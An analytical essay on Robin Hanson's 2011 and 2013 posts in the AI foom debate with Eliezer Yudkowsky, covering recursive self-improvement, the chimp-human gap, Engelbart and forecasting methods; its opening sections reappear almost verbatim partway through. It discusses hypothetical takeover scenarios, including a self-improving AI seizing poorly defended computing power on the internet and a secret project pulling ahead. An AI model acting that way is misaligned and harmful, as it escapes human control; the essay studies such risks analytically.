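# Robin Hanson's 2011 and 2013 posts on the AI foom debate

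## The foom debate and how the two posts came about

The foom debate is a disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. They debated this in 2008, mostly in November and December, on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and again before a live audience in June 2011. Hanson restated his side in later posts, including *Debating Yudkowsky* (3 July 2011) and *Foom Debate, Again* (18 February 2013).

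Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and did early work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He had earlier trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He had helped start it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. MIRI later collected the whole exchange in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

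A foom, or local intelligence explosion, happens when one AI project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined. On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky estimated that a foom would take weeks or hours, and described a machine that could soon produce technology humans would need decades to develop. Ten days later, he added that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years.

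Hanson expects machines to surpass humans at most mental work and the world to change very fast afterward, but he denies that one project will capture the gains. On stage in 2011, he expected the shift of intelligence into machines to come within a century. He reads economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, and he estimated in 2008 that in the next mode it would double every week to month. Yudkowsky wrote that most critics of foom object to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". The two objections are easy to confuse, but rapid progress in AI is not by itself evidence against Hanson's.

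### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls optimization power, the ability of a process to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Joining the parts of a car at random will almost certainly produce nothing that moves, while an engineer can reliably assemble them into a working car. Natural selection does something comparable when it produces a cat, though it has no foresight.

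Yudkowsky argues in his ebook with Hanson that, through nearly all of history, whatever did the optimizing stayed the same while its products accumulated. Natural selection made cats, but cats did not improve natural selection, and human brains made science, but science has not rewired the brain. He thinks the few small exceptions, such as sex in biology and writing in human culture, were important enough to start new epochs. An AI that understood its own code could entirely remove the separation between the optimizer and its products. It could do this through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved AI then makes further improvements.

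He also puts the change into symbols. Let y be the cumulative output of a process and t the time. With a fixed optimizer, output depends on time alone:

y = f(t)

If the output goes back into the optimizer, the rate of growth depends on how much output there already is:

dy/dt = f(y)

He illustrates this with a bond. If an owner spends the interest each year, the total interest collected grows linearly, y = m·t. If an owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total follows dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). With a $100 bond that pays 10% a year, the first owner collects $500 in interest over fifty years, while the second ends up with about $11,700.

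Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but he drew a qualitative forecast from them, that a self-improving system should either stall or explode. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and never improve again. A nuclear chain reaction shows how little may separate the two outcomes. After ten thousand rounds, the reaction shrinks to a quarter of one percent of its starting size if each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average, but grows about four hundredfold if each releases 1.0006.

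Depending on the shape of f, growth can also fall between a standstill and an explosion. If dy/dt equals the square root of y, for example, output grows roughly with the square of time. Hanson made a related objection in 2008. He wrote that economies contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, and that these usually add up to plain exponential growth, so a foom needs a loop much stronger than everything that damps it. Yudkowsky therefore needed some reason to think that improvements to a mind do not get steeply harder to find.

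He found it in the step from chimpanzee to human. Only about five million years separate the two lines, which he argued was too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. The two species have almost the same brain areas. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimp's, yet four chimps cannot compete with one human, and chimps contribute to no branch of science. If blind selection at a roughly constant pressure got that far without visibly slowing down, he saw no reason to expect progress to stop just above the human level, especially for a designer that understands what it is changing. This is his best evidence, but he conceded at the 2011 debate that he was "trying to reason from one sample".

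The turning point in Yudkowsky's story is the first working prototype, which he describes in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, typed up by a reader from the recording. A small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, a "brain in a box in a basement". The AI can run small experiments to find out which of its mental processes work better, while everyone else still thinks with brains that nobody can modify. Neurons fire around 200 times a second and a laptop chip of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, so Yudkowsky imagined a mind like ours running a million times faster and experiencing a subjective year in 31 seconds. He also expected the AI to find a lot of poorly defended computing power on the internet. In this scenario, the gains stay local because one project crosses the threshold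 alone and pulls away before a second one arrives.

The claim also doesn't require all of the AI's growth to happen in a week. When Hanson described it as growth by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, Yudkowsky corrected him. Yudkowsky had in mind some years of human work to bring the AI to the critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold gain before it acquired nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule), and further gains afterwards.

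### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the November 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has chosen a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of this improvement, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

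The next day he offered a real candidate. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer, argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. He then led a skilled team that did this. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of the rest of the industry. The team had as good a head start on a self-improving technology as any group ever had. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made its members radically productive, even at improving their tools.

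Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed a decisive idea. He thought that even seeing modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate slowly across a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if that is the reason UberTool looks absurd, a small team of self-improving AIs is more plausible.

Yudkowsky answered that the loop in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak, because better word processing did not improve the engineers' brains, which did nearly all the work. The statistician Olle Häggström, who reviewed the ebook in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) and on the whole leaned towards Yudkowsky, was not sure that this settled the matter. If writing takes up 2% of research and the thinking that an AI could improve takes up 90%, a perfect word processor saves at most 2%, while perfect thinking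 makes research ten times as fast. The remaining tenth, such as waiting for experiments and deliveries, would then limit any further speedup. A clever enough AI might speed up those things too, but Häggström objected that one could have said the same of word processors. This seems to me a fair objection to the mathematics of the loop, though a tenfold lead in research would still be very large for one project.

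## The foom debate and how the two posts came about

The foom debate is a disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. They debated the question in 2008, mostly in November and December, on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They debated it again before a live audience in June 2011. Hanson restated his side in later posts, including *Debating Yudkowsky* (3 July 2011) and *Foom Debate, Again* (18 February 2013).

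Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and did early work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Earlier, he trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He had helped start it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. MIRI later collected the exchange in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

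A foom, or local intelligence explosion, is an event in which one AI project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that this would take weeks or hours, and described a machine that could soon produce technology humans would need decades to develop. Ten days later he added that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years.

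This scenario raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether machines will surpass humans at most mental work, how fast the world will then change, and whether one project will capture the gains. Hanson thinks machines will surpass humans, and on stage in 2011 he expected much of society's intelligence to move into machines within a century. He also expects the world to change very fast. He reads economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, and he estimated in 2008 that in the next mode it would double every week to month. But he denies that one project will capture the gains. Yudkowsky recognized this, writing that most critics of foom object to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Rapid progress in AI is therefore not by itself evidence against Hanson's position.

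### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls optimization power, the ability of a process to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Joining car parts at random would almost certainly produce nothing that moves, but an engineer can reliably assemble them into a working car. Natural selection also hits a small target when it produces a cat, though it has no foresight.

Yudkowsky argues in his ebook with Hanson that through nearly all of history, the process doing the optimizing stayed the same while its products accumulated. For example, natural selection produced cats without cats improving natural selection, and human brains produced science, which has not rewired the brain. He thinks the few small exceptions, such as sex in biology and writing in human culture, were important enough to begin new epochs. An AI that understood its own code could completely remove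 the separation between the optimizer and its products. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved AI then makes further improvements.

He also puts the change into symbols. Let y be the cumulative output of a process and t the time. With a fixed optimizer, output depends on time alone:

y = f(t)

If the output goes back into the optimizer, the rate of growth depends on how much output there already is:

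dy/dt = f(y)

He illustrates this with a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year collects a total that grows linearly, y = m·t. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds has a total that follows dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). If a $100 bond pays 10% a year, the first owner collects $500 in interest over fifty years, while the second ends up with about $11,700.

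Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but he used them to forecast qualitatively that a self-improving system should either stall or explode. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and never improve again. A nuclear chain reaction shows how little may separate the two outcomes. If each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to a quarter of one percent of its starting size after ten thousand rounds, but at 1.0006 it grows about four hundredfold.

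The mathematics also allows growth between a standstill and an explosion, depending on the shape of f. If dy/dt equals the square root of y, for example, output grows roughly with the square of time. Hanson made a related complaint in 2008. He wrote that economies contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, and that these usually add up to plain exponential growth, so a foom needs a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason to think that improvements to a mind do not get steeply harder to find.

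He found it in the step from chimpanzee to human. He argued that the roughly five million years separating the two lines were too few for evolution to build much complex new machinery. The brain areas are almost the same. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimp's, yet four chimps cannot compete with one human, and chimps do not do better in any branch of science. If blind selection under roughly constant pressure got that far without visibly slowing down, he saw no reason to expect a limit just above the human level, especially for a designer that understands what it is changing. This is his best evidence, but it is only one case, as he conceded at the 2011 debate.

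The turning point in Yudkowsky's story is the first working prototype, which he describes in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, a text that a listener typed up from the recording. A small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, a "brain in a box in a basement". The AI can run small experiments to find out which of its mental processes work better, while everyone else still thinks with brains that nobody can modify. Yudkowsky put the brain's speed at about 200 cycles a second and his laptop's at two billion. He imagined a mind like ours working a million times faster, so that a subjective year would pass in 31 seconds. He also expected the AI to find a great deal of poorly defended computing power on the internet. In this scenario, the gains stay local because one project crosses the threshold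 alone and pulls away before a second one arrives.

Hanson described Yudkowsky's claim as an AI growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him. He had in mind some years of work to bring the AI to the critical point, then a gain of a hundredfold to a millionfold before it acquired nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule), and further gains afterwards.

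### UberTool, Engelbart and the odds

Hanson had opened the November 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has picked a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

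The next day he offered a real candidate. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer, argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. He then led a skilled team that tried to do this, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any group had a head start on a self-improving technology, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made its members radically productive, even at improving their tools.

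Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some decisive idea. He thought that even a glimpse of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, the same plan would be reasonable for a small team of AIs.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools left the engineers' brains unchanged. The statistician Olle Häggström, who reviewed the ebook in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) and on the whole leaned towards Yudkowsky, was not sure that this kind of answer settles the matter. If writing takes up 2% of research and the thinking inside an AI takes up 90%, a perfect word processor saves 2% at most. Instant thinking would make research ten times as fast, but the remaining tenth, the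 logistics outside the AI, would then limit the pace. A clever enough AI might speed up the logistics too, but Häggström objected that one could say the same of word processors. His objection weakens the case for a loop that runs on without limit. It weakens the case for one project gaining a large lead much less, since a tenfold advantage in research would already be enormous.

On 18 November Hanson summarized where he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should be working on making it "friendly". They differed modestly over the route, as Hanson expected emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, to come before AI that people program by hand. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless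 to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even at his own figure, Hanson was glad that somebody was working on the danger, but he worried that people who overrated it would neglect other futures.

### Inside and outside views

A disagreement about how to forecast lay behind the odds. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons about a case's own causes and details, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes setting out with some colleagues in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year of good progress, each of them guessed how long a full draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the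 only curriculum expert in the room how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The group's own book ended up taking eight years.

Kahneman calls it a fluke that the forecast came so close. He claims only that the outside view generally gives a roughly correct estimate if you choose the reference class properly. That choice is easy for textbooks, but for an event that has never happened it may be most of the argument. As LessWrong's *inside outside view* records, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the lesson applies to such events. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems that closely resemble earlier ones and on which people tend to be far too optimistic. For something new in kind, he would rather trace the causes and settle for loose conclusions without numbers, such as "things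 should speed up here". Hanson disliked the contrast between the two approaches. He replied that every forecast leaves out some details and keeps others, and that what matters is whether the chosen concepts have proved useful for the purpose. He took his own concepts from the study of economic growth.

### Jane Street and the two posts

By 2011 Yudkowsky had moved to his own blog, LessWrong, and the trading firm Jane Street Capital invited both men to debate the matter in person. The debate took place on 29 June. Hanson wrote the following Sunday that it was "on Wednesday", which matches that date. The LessWrong wiki gives "Wednesday June 30", but 30 June was a Thursday.

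According to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky*, the motion was that whoever moves first in an intelligence explosion will soon control "a much larger fraction of their new world" than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. This is a weaker claim than foom. Hanson holds that the first farmers and the first industrial regions gained only a modest advantage over those who followed, so a listener could vote for the motion without believing that anyone will take over the world.

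Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson lost seven, so Hanson's share rose from 47% to 51%. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and the figures don't show how many listeners changed sides and how many stopped voting. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific and remarked that many more people were now undecided. Hanson put his own "win" in quotation marks. He wrote that contrarians usually gain votes in such debates, and that he had done so before, against the economist Bryan Caplan, when the count went from 42–10 to 25–20.

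Hanson wrote the 2011 post four days after the event, to set out his current position and to answer six reasons Yudkowsky had given on stage for expecting big undiscovered insights into how minds work. The 2013 post responded to a comment Yudkowsky had made on LessWrong in June 2012. Yudkowsky had complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite comparison, and named Hanson as someone who treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy for AI. Hanson did not think this described his view, and in the post, eight months after the comment, he tried to explain more exactly what he used those comparisons for.

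MIRI reprinted both posts in the ebook later in 2013. In the PDF, they appear between the transcript of the Jane Street debate (pages 431 to 492) and a long summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala, which starts on page 505. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, asked Sotala for the summary in spring 2012. Sotala dated the printed version 28 January 2013, three weeks before Hanson published *Foom Debate, Again*.

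## The 2011 post: could a few big insights be enough?

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson reduces the disagreement to one question: how "chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking? Architecture means the general design of a mind, as opposed to its content, the specific things it knows and can do. An insight is chunky if it brings a large gain by itself. He means insights that would improve thinking about every subject but that ordinary humans could not learn, because only a restructured brain could use them.

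### What a foom would take

Hanson describes what would have to happen for Yudkowsky to be right. In his scenario, many such insights remain to be found, and AI research has reached a pivotal stage. One team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. This AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, even though those teams share their results. It finds one, restructures itself, searches faster still, and continues until it is fantastically good at thinking in general. It still knows almost nothing about the world, but it now learns so fast that within a few weeks it knows more than everyone else combined. Hanson adds that a single strong enough insight could take the AI to this level in one step.

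This scenario is demanding because the AI has to outpace all the other teams combined. If it searches ten times as fast as its best rival, but a hundred such rivals pool their results, the rivals will still find most of the next insights.

Yudkowsky did not think the AI would need many big insights. At the debate he guessed that about ten insights into intelligence were missing, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He suggested that a secretive project might have five big insights of its own and take another ten from what others published. When Hanson objected that a box in a basement would need a whole series of architectural advantages to beat the world, Yudkowsky answered that one or two would be enough.

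Hanson does not count the advantages of silicon or self-modifying code as chunky insights, because every competing team has them. When Yudkowsky held up his laptop on stage and compared its speed with a neuron's, Hanson replied that lots of people have those machines in their basements. A millionfold speedup that all teams share speeds up the whole world without giving any team a lead.

This is a good reason if several teams have a working AI at about the same time. But Yudkowsky expected one team to build one first. Until a second team succeeds, the rivals' chips can run only ordinary software, and only the first team has a mind that runs at the speed of silicon. Hanson's exclusion therefore depends on the gap between the first two teams being short compared with the time the first AI needs to pull away, and Yudkowsky disputed that assumption.

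### Yudkowsky's six reasons and Hanson's answers

Hanson considerably condensed some of Yudkowsky's six reasons for expecting such insights, as a comparison with the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky shows.

Hanson first considers whether IQ might suggest that a single improvement could make a machine better at everything. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor, g, captures much of this pattern. Hanson answers that the pattern could have other causes. People who are clever in one way may have children with people who are clever in another, different abilities may support each other, or some chemical resource may affect the whole brain. He sees little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a piece of architecture that others lack.

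Yudkowsky had in fact argued on stage that healthy people all have the same complex brain machinery. If a mechanism needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only 0.1% of people would have the whole mechanism, so evolution can't build it that way. He also called g "pretty weak evidence" and put more weight on the practical effect of IQ. He thought a firm would do noticeably worse if all its staff were thirty IQ points lower, although thirty points is a tiny change compared with redesigning a brain. Hanson's alternative causes weaken the inference from g, but they don't affect Yudkowsky's argument about IQ's practical effect.

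Yudkowsky cited the Wason selection task as evidence that human reasoning fails. An experimenter lays out cards with a number on one side and a letter on the other, and asks which cards to turn over to test the rule that an even number always has a vowel on its back. The right choice is the even numbers and the consonants, since only those can break the rule, but most people get it wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain is terribly designed and could be improved a great deal. Hanson replied that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it is unclear how much people's biases hurt them in real choices. He expected cheaper computing to make future minds more reliable, but hardly considered that a new insight. His reply offers another explanation for the same failures, but doesn't try to measure how much harm they do.

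The third reason is human dominance over chimpanzees, the core of Yudkowsky's case. At the debate he mentioned one estimate that natural selection can add about one bit of information to a genome per generation, though another calculation gives a higher limit. At one bit per twenty-year generation, five million years would add about 31 kilobytes, which is very little to account for the difference between a chimp and a physicist.

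Hanson credits culture. Language let humans pass on insights more precisely, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for those insights. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then it grows rapidly. Chimps could neither copy humans nor work alongside them, so they gained nothing from humans developing culture first, but latecomers to the farming and industrial revolutions still made big gains.

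The culture story explains human success without a large architectural advantage, but it also includes a threshold, and a small change that takes a species past it can have an enormous effect. Yudkowsky's argument needs something close to that. Hanson gave a better answer on stage, where he granted that something special had happened to humans and asked how many more such things there were. Yudkowsky could not point to a second case. Hanson's remark about copying is also directly relevant to whether gains stay local, because rival AI teams can learn from each other in ways that chimps could not learn from us.

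Hanson's reply about chimps and science is weaker. Yudkowsky had brought up Kanzi, an ape who learned some human skills by watching people teach his mother, but never became a scientist. Hanson answered that people with low IQs can't work at the top of society either, and nobody thinks they lack a special architecture. He argued that chimps are clever enough for many simple jobs but fail at them because, like most undomesticated animals, they won't take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimps would make good scientists, Hanson said only that they could do a lot of things, including some of the less demanding work in laboratories. The lack of domestication may explain why chimps don't do simple jobs, but it doesn't explain why they don't do science.

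Yudkowsky also described science as a "core trick" that people found once and then applied to chemistry, biology and everything else. Hanson replies that science needed enough people and communication to become feasible, that people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, and that it required no change to the brain. Because of that last point, the invention of science is not evidence for undiscovered brain architecture. Yudkowsky can still cite science as one general method that greatly speeds up the production of knowledge. Hanson's only answer to that is his claim about earlier attempts, and he names none.

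The last item on the list differs most from what Yudkowsky said. In Hanson's version, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about any subject, focus on architecture and share little content. Hanson answers that they are a small community, that the vast majority of AI researchers collect small insights, and that a group's interest in architecture hardly proves that working on it is productive. He adds that academia discourages large projects because small changes to them are hard to publish. These points refute the reason as Hanson lists it, but Yudkowsky had been talking about leading AI projects in general. He compared them to species, whose members exchange genes only with each other. He argued that AI teams don't trade their work as companies in an economy do, so one team could get far ahead. On stage, Hanson replied by predicting that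 a mature AI industry would develop shared standards, as the car industry did.

Hanson left another of Yudkowsky's arguments off the list. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Yudkowsky considered at least 90% of that junk, so the inherited design of the whole body must fit in about 75 megabytes. He concluded that the brain is simpler than Windows Vista. This usefully limits how much architecture there can be, but 75 megabytes has room for thousands of small tricks, so the argument does not settle whether the important insights are few and big.

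### Hanson's own five reasons

Hanson starts with research on innovation. He writes that it attributes most value to many small improvements, and that more useful and widely applicable innovations are rarer and usually need more small supporting innovations. "Intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, so one insight that improved all of it would be an extreme case.

He had made the same argument in 2010 with a parody about cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organized the city, and nobody fully understood why it worked. Someone could therefore worry that a genius would discover the mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting lots of details right. Hanson thinks minds are similar. Yudkowsky replied at the debate that intelligence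 is more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. He accepted that a superintelligence would eventually improve in small steps, but expected very large insights at the beginning. The innovation research gives Hanson a good reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't show whether minds are more like cities or cars.

His second reason comes from the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson says that none of these immediately enabled the world to support more people. Each only made the number it could support grow faster, apparently by spreading innovations further and more quickly. He infers that any improvement in brain architecture at the origin of humans must mainly have helped innovations to spread. Even if this is correct, it only partly supports his case, because a project that kept a higher growth rate to itself would also start with no immediate gain but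 would eventually overtake everyone. His argument also requires that the benefits spread to others.

He also reports that older AI researchers see little new in their field. When someone proposes a new architecture, they recognize an old one with its parts rearranged. Hanson had worked in AI and knew these people, but this evidence is still anecdotal, and it fits poorly with something he wrote in the comments. A reader he addresses as Kip suggested that the decisive step might be a modest trick of implementation or integration. Hanson replied that any trick that took a machine from complete inability to full ability would count as a huge architectural innovation. Kip objected that adding oxygen to a space station makes it go from useless to useful, yet nobody would call oxygen a huge innovation. If Hanson's definition is right, a rearrangement of old parts could also be a chunky insight,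 so the veterans' lack of surprise is not much evidence against one.

The fourth reason is the experience of the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who built Eurisko, the self-improving program that Yudkowsky most admired. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discover new concepts and new heuristics. In one experiment it designed fleets for the war game Traveller. George Johnson describes how it began with random changes, found that more ships, more armour and smaller ships won battles, and turned those lessons into new rules. Each concept was labelled with the name of its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but increasingly it was one of Eurisko's own heuristics.

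Eurisko's growth eventually slowed, and Lenat concluded that the program didn't know enough, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligence requires no sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure. One of their examples is Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules by using knowledge where it would otherwise have needed a cleverer search. For one chemical formula, the geometry of space alone allowed 42,867,912 candidates. The rules of chemical bonding cut these to about 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge brought them down to about 1.1 million. Rules for reading one more kind of measurement left a single candidate.

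But human chemists had supplied that knowledge. Yudkowsky argued on stage that Hanson must show not only that minds need content, but also that there is no master trick for producing it. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown report that discovering new heuristics was much harder than expected, and they give a crucial role to representation, the form in which a program holds its concepts. By 1993, however, Lenat was grouping architecture, implementation and representation together as "empty AIR" and calling content the bottleneck. His experience supports Hanson's view that knowledge matters a great deal, but it is less clear evidence that design matters little.

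Lenat acted on his conclusion by starting Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In 2008 Yudkowsky called nearly all of this knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English word in the system with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. In the 2011 post he concedes that Cyc doesn't learn fast and suggests that it may have too little content, or the wrong content or format. These excuses are reasonable, but there are so many of them that it is hard to count Cyc's slow learning as evidence against the theory.

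Finally, Hanson points to recent successes in AI. He writes that most came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that the biggest recent ones came from combining many small contributions. He cites Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, and an essay in which the AI researcher Peter Norvig defended statistical models built from large amounts of data against the linguist Noam Chomsky. On stage, Hanson summarized Norvig as saying that no simple, elegant theory of language exists. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a discussion on LessWrong, thought that Hanson had misread Norvig and that Norvig had only defended complex models as useful. Watson fits Hanson's pattern, but it was built for one kind of task, and the dispute was about undiscovered insights into thinking in general.

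### Do the insights have to be chunky?

Patri, a commenter on Hanson's post, questioned Hanson's framing. He compared insights to ore in mines, some of which only a sufficiently intelligent researcher can enter. Humans may have emptied the best mines open to them. The first AI smarter than humans would then enter new ones, and what it found there could make it smart enough to enter the next. He argued that no single insight has to be large, and that the advantages of silicon would not be equally available to everyone, because only the team with the smarter AI could exploit the improvements it discovered.

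Hanson replied that if only one team has an AI that can see what no number of human-level minds working together can see, Patri has already assumed a huge gap between teams, "which is what is at issue". Hanson is half right, because Patri does need the first AI to outdo the combined field and gives no argument that it would. But Patri doesn't have to assume a huge gap at the start. Some team will be first, and a small head start could be enough if its AI improves quickly before the second team arrives. Hanson had accepted part of this at the debate, when he agreed with a listener that a faster rise through the human level makes a local outcome more likely, if all other speeds stay the same. His reply shows that Patri has not proved his case, but it doesn't answer Patri's question by showing that a foom requires chunky insights.

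Another commenter suggested that if the best human researcher has H insights a week, the first superior AI might have 10H or 100H, even if each one is small. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the field. If a thousand researchers each have a tenth of H, they produce 100H together, so an AI with 10H would add a tenth to the world's output and an AI with 100H would double it. Doubling it would be an extraordinary achievement for one project, but the AI would only match its rivals combined.

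Patri also argued that small differences in growth add up. Suppose that the world's computing power grows by 59% a year, which means doubling every eighteen months, and that one project's grows by 69% thanks to its AI. After t years, the project has gained on the world by a factor of

(1.69 / 1.59)^t ≈ 1.063^t

At these rates, the project's computing power relative to the world's doubles about every eleven years, so a project that began with a thousandth of the world's computing power would need more than a century to catch up. Patri acknowledged that his example doesn't produce an explosion in weeks, but he expected the difference in growth rates to widen as the project's AI improved. Hanson asked whether the AI was supposed to build its own entire hardware industry. This is a strong reply to the example, since a better chip design still needs factories, and chipmakers sell to everyone.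 It is weaker against software improvements, which a project can keep private.

Hanson himself had described one way a group could gain a sudden local advantage without any insight into thinking. A brain emulation is useless until it is almost exactly right, and then it works as well as the original. If computing were already cheap when the first one worked, its makers could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this timing unlikely. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* applied the same reasoning to other kinds of AI. Even if AI improves gradually and publicly up to the level of a chimp, one group might secretly take the last step to human level and then run its AI on cheap hardware. This scenario also depends on how large the last step is and how long the group can keep it secret.

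Others in the discussion thought a government could keep such a secret. One pointed out that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and that four years would be a very long time for a self-improving AI. According to the same commenter, Hanson regarded the Manhattan Project as a wartime anomaly. A superpower starts with a large share of the world's resources, so its victory would not be a foom in the sense Hanson was disputing, though the difference might not matter to the losers.

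## The 2013 post: which past events should AI be compared with?

Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which people argue by comparing AI with different things and settle nothing, because anyone can find another comparison. Hanson was one of his examples. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared AI with technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate, as computer chips do. Someone else compared it with evolution and expected nature to stay "red in tooth and claw". Hanson, on Yudkowsky's account, compared it with farming and industry and concluded that many AIs would compete until they lived at subsistence level. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they took a particular proposal and tried to work out what would happen.

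In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson answers that he never claimed there was "one true analogy". He uses the past to form a prior, an estimate of how likely something is before one looks at its details. He doesn't think a hidden law forces the next great change to have the same causes as earlier ones or to arrive on schedule.

### Hanson's argument

If a cheap machine in a basement took over the world in a weekend, the world's general capacity to get things done would suddenly start growing much faster, and the faster growth would last. Hanson counts three earlier events that had this effect: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He draws a "useful if weak" prior from them. Such events are very rare, each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to have happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations.

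Over the same few million years, many dozens of other growth factors came and went without any such effect. Hanson grants that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But new factors have hardly ever caused a lasting jump in overall growth, so he thinks this one probably won't cause a foom, unless the categories we use to explain growth suggest that it is unusually likely to.

Hanson wants those categories to be vetted abstractions, concepts that a large community of researchers has used on related problems and found useful. For broad growth, he thinks most of them should come from economics. He thinks one should study many formal models of growth and their applications, collect what seems to have raised or lowered growth and under what conditions, and only then judge what an AI foom resembles. He allows that a new problem may need some new concepts. He also expects that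 once people have seen AIs substantially improve themselves, those observations will influence the concepts used to study growth.

He had explained the claim about sharing four weeks earlier, in *A History Of Foom* (2013). He again credited culture in the case of the first humans. Farmers had long trade routes, and the seeds and animals that moved along them carried innovations to people who didn't need to learn the details. The early gains of the industrial revolution came from farmers who ran small trials and reported them through journals and societies to others with similar soil and crops. Such specialist networks later spread improvements in machines even faster.

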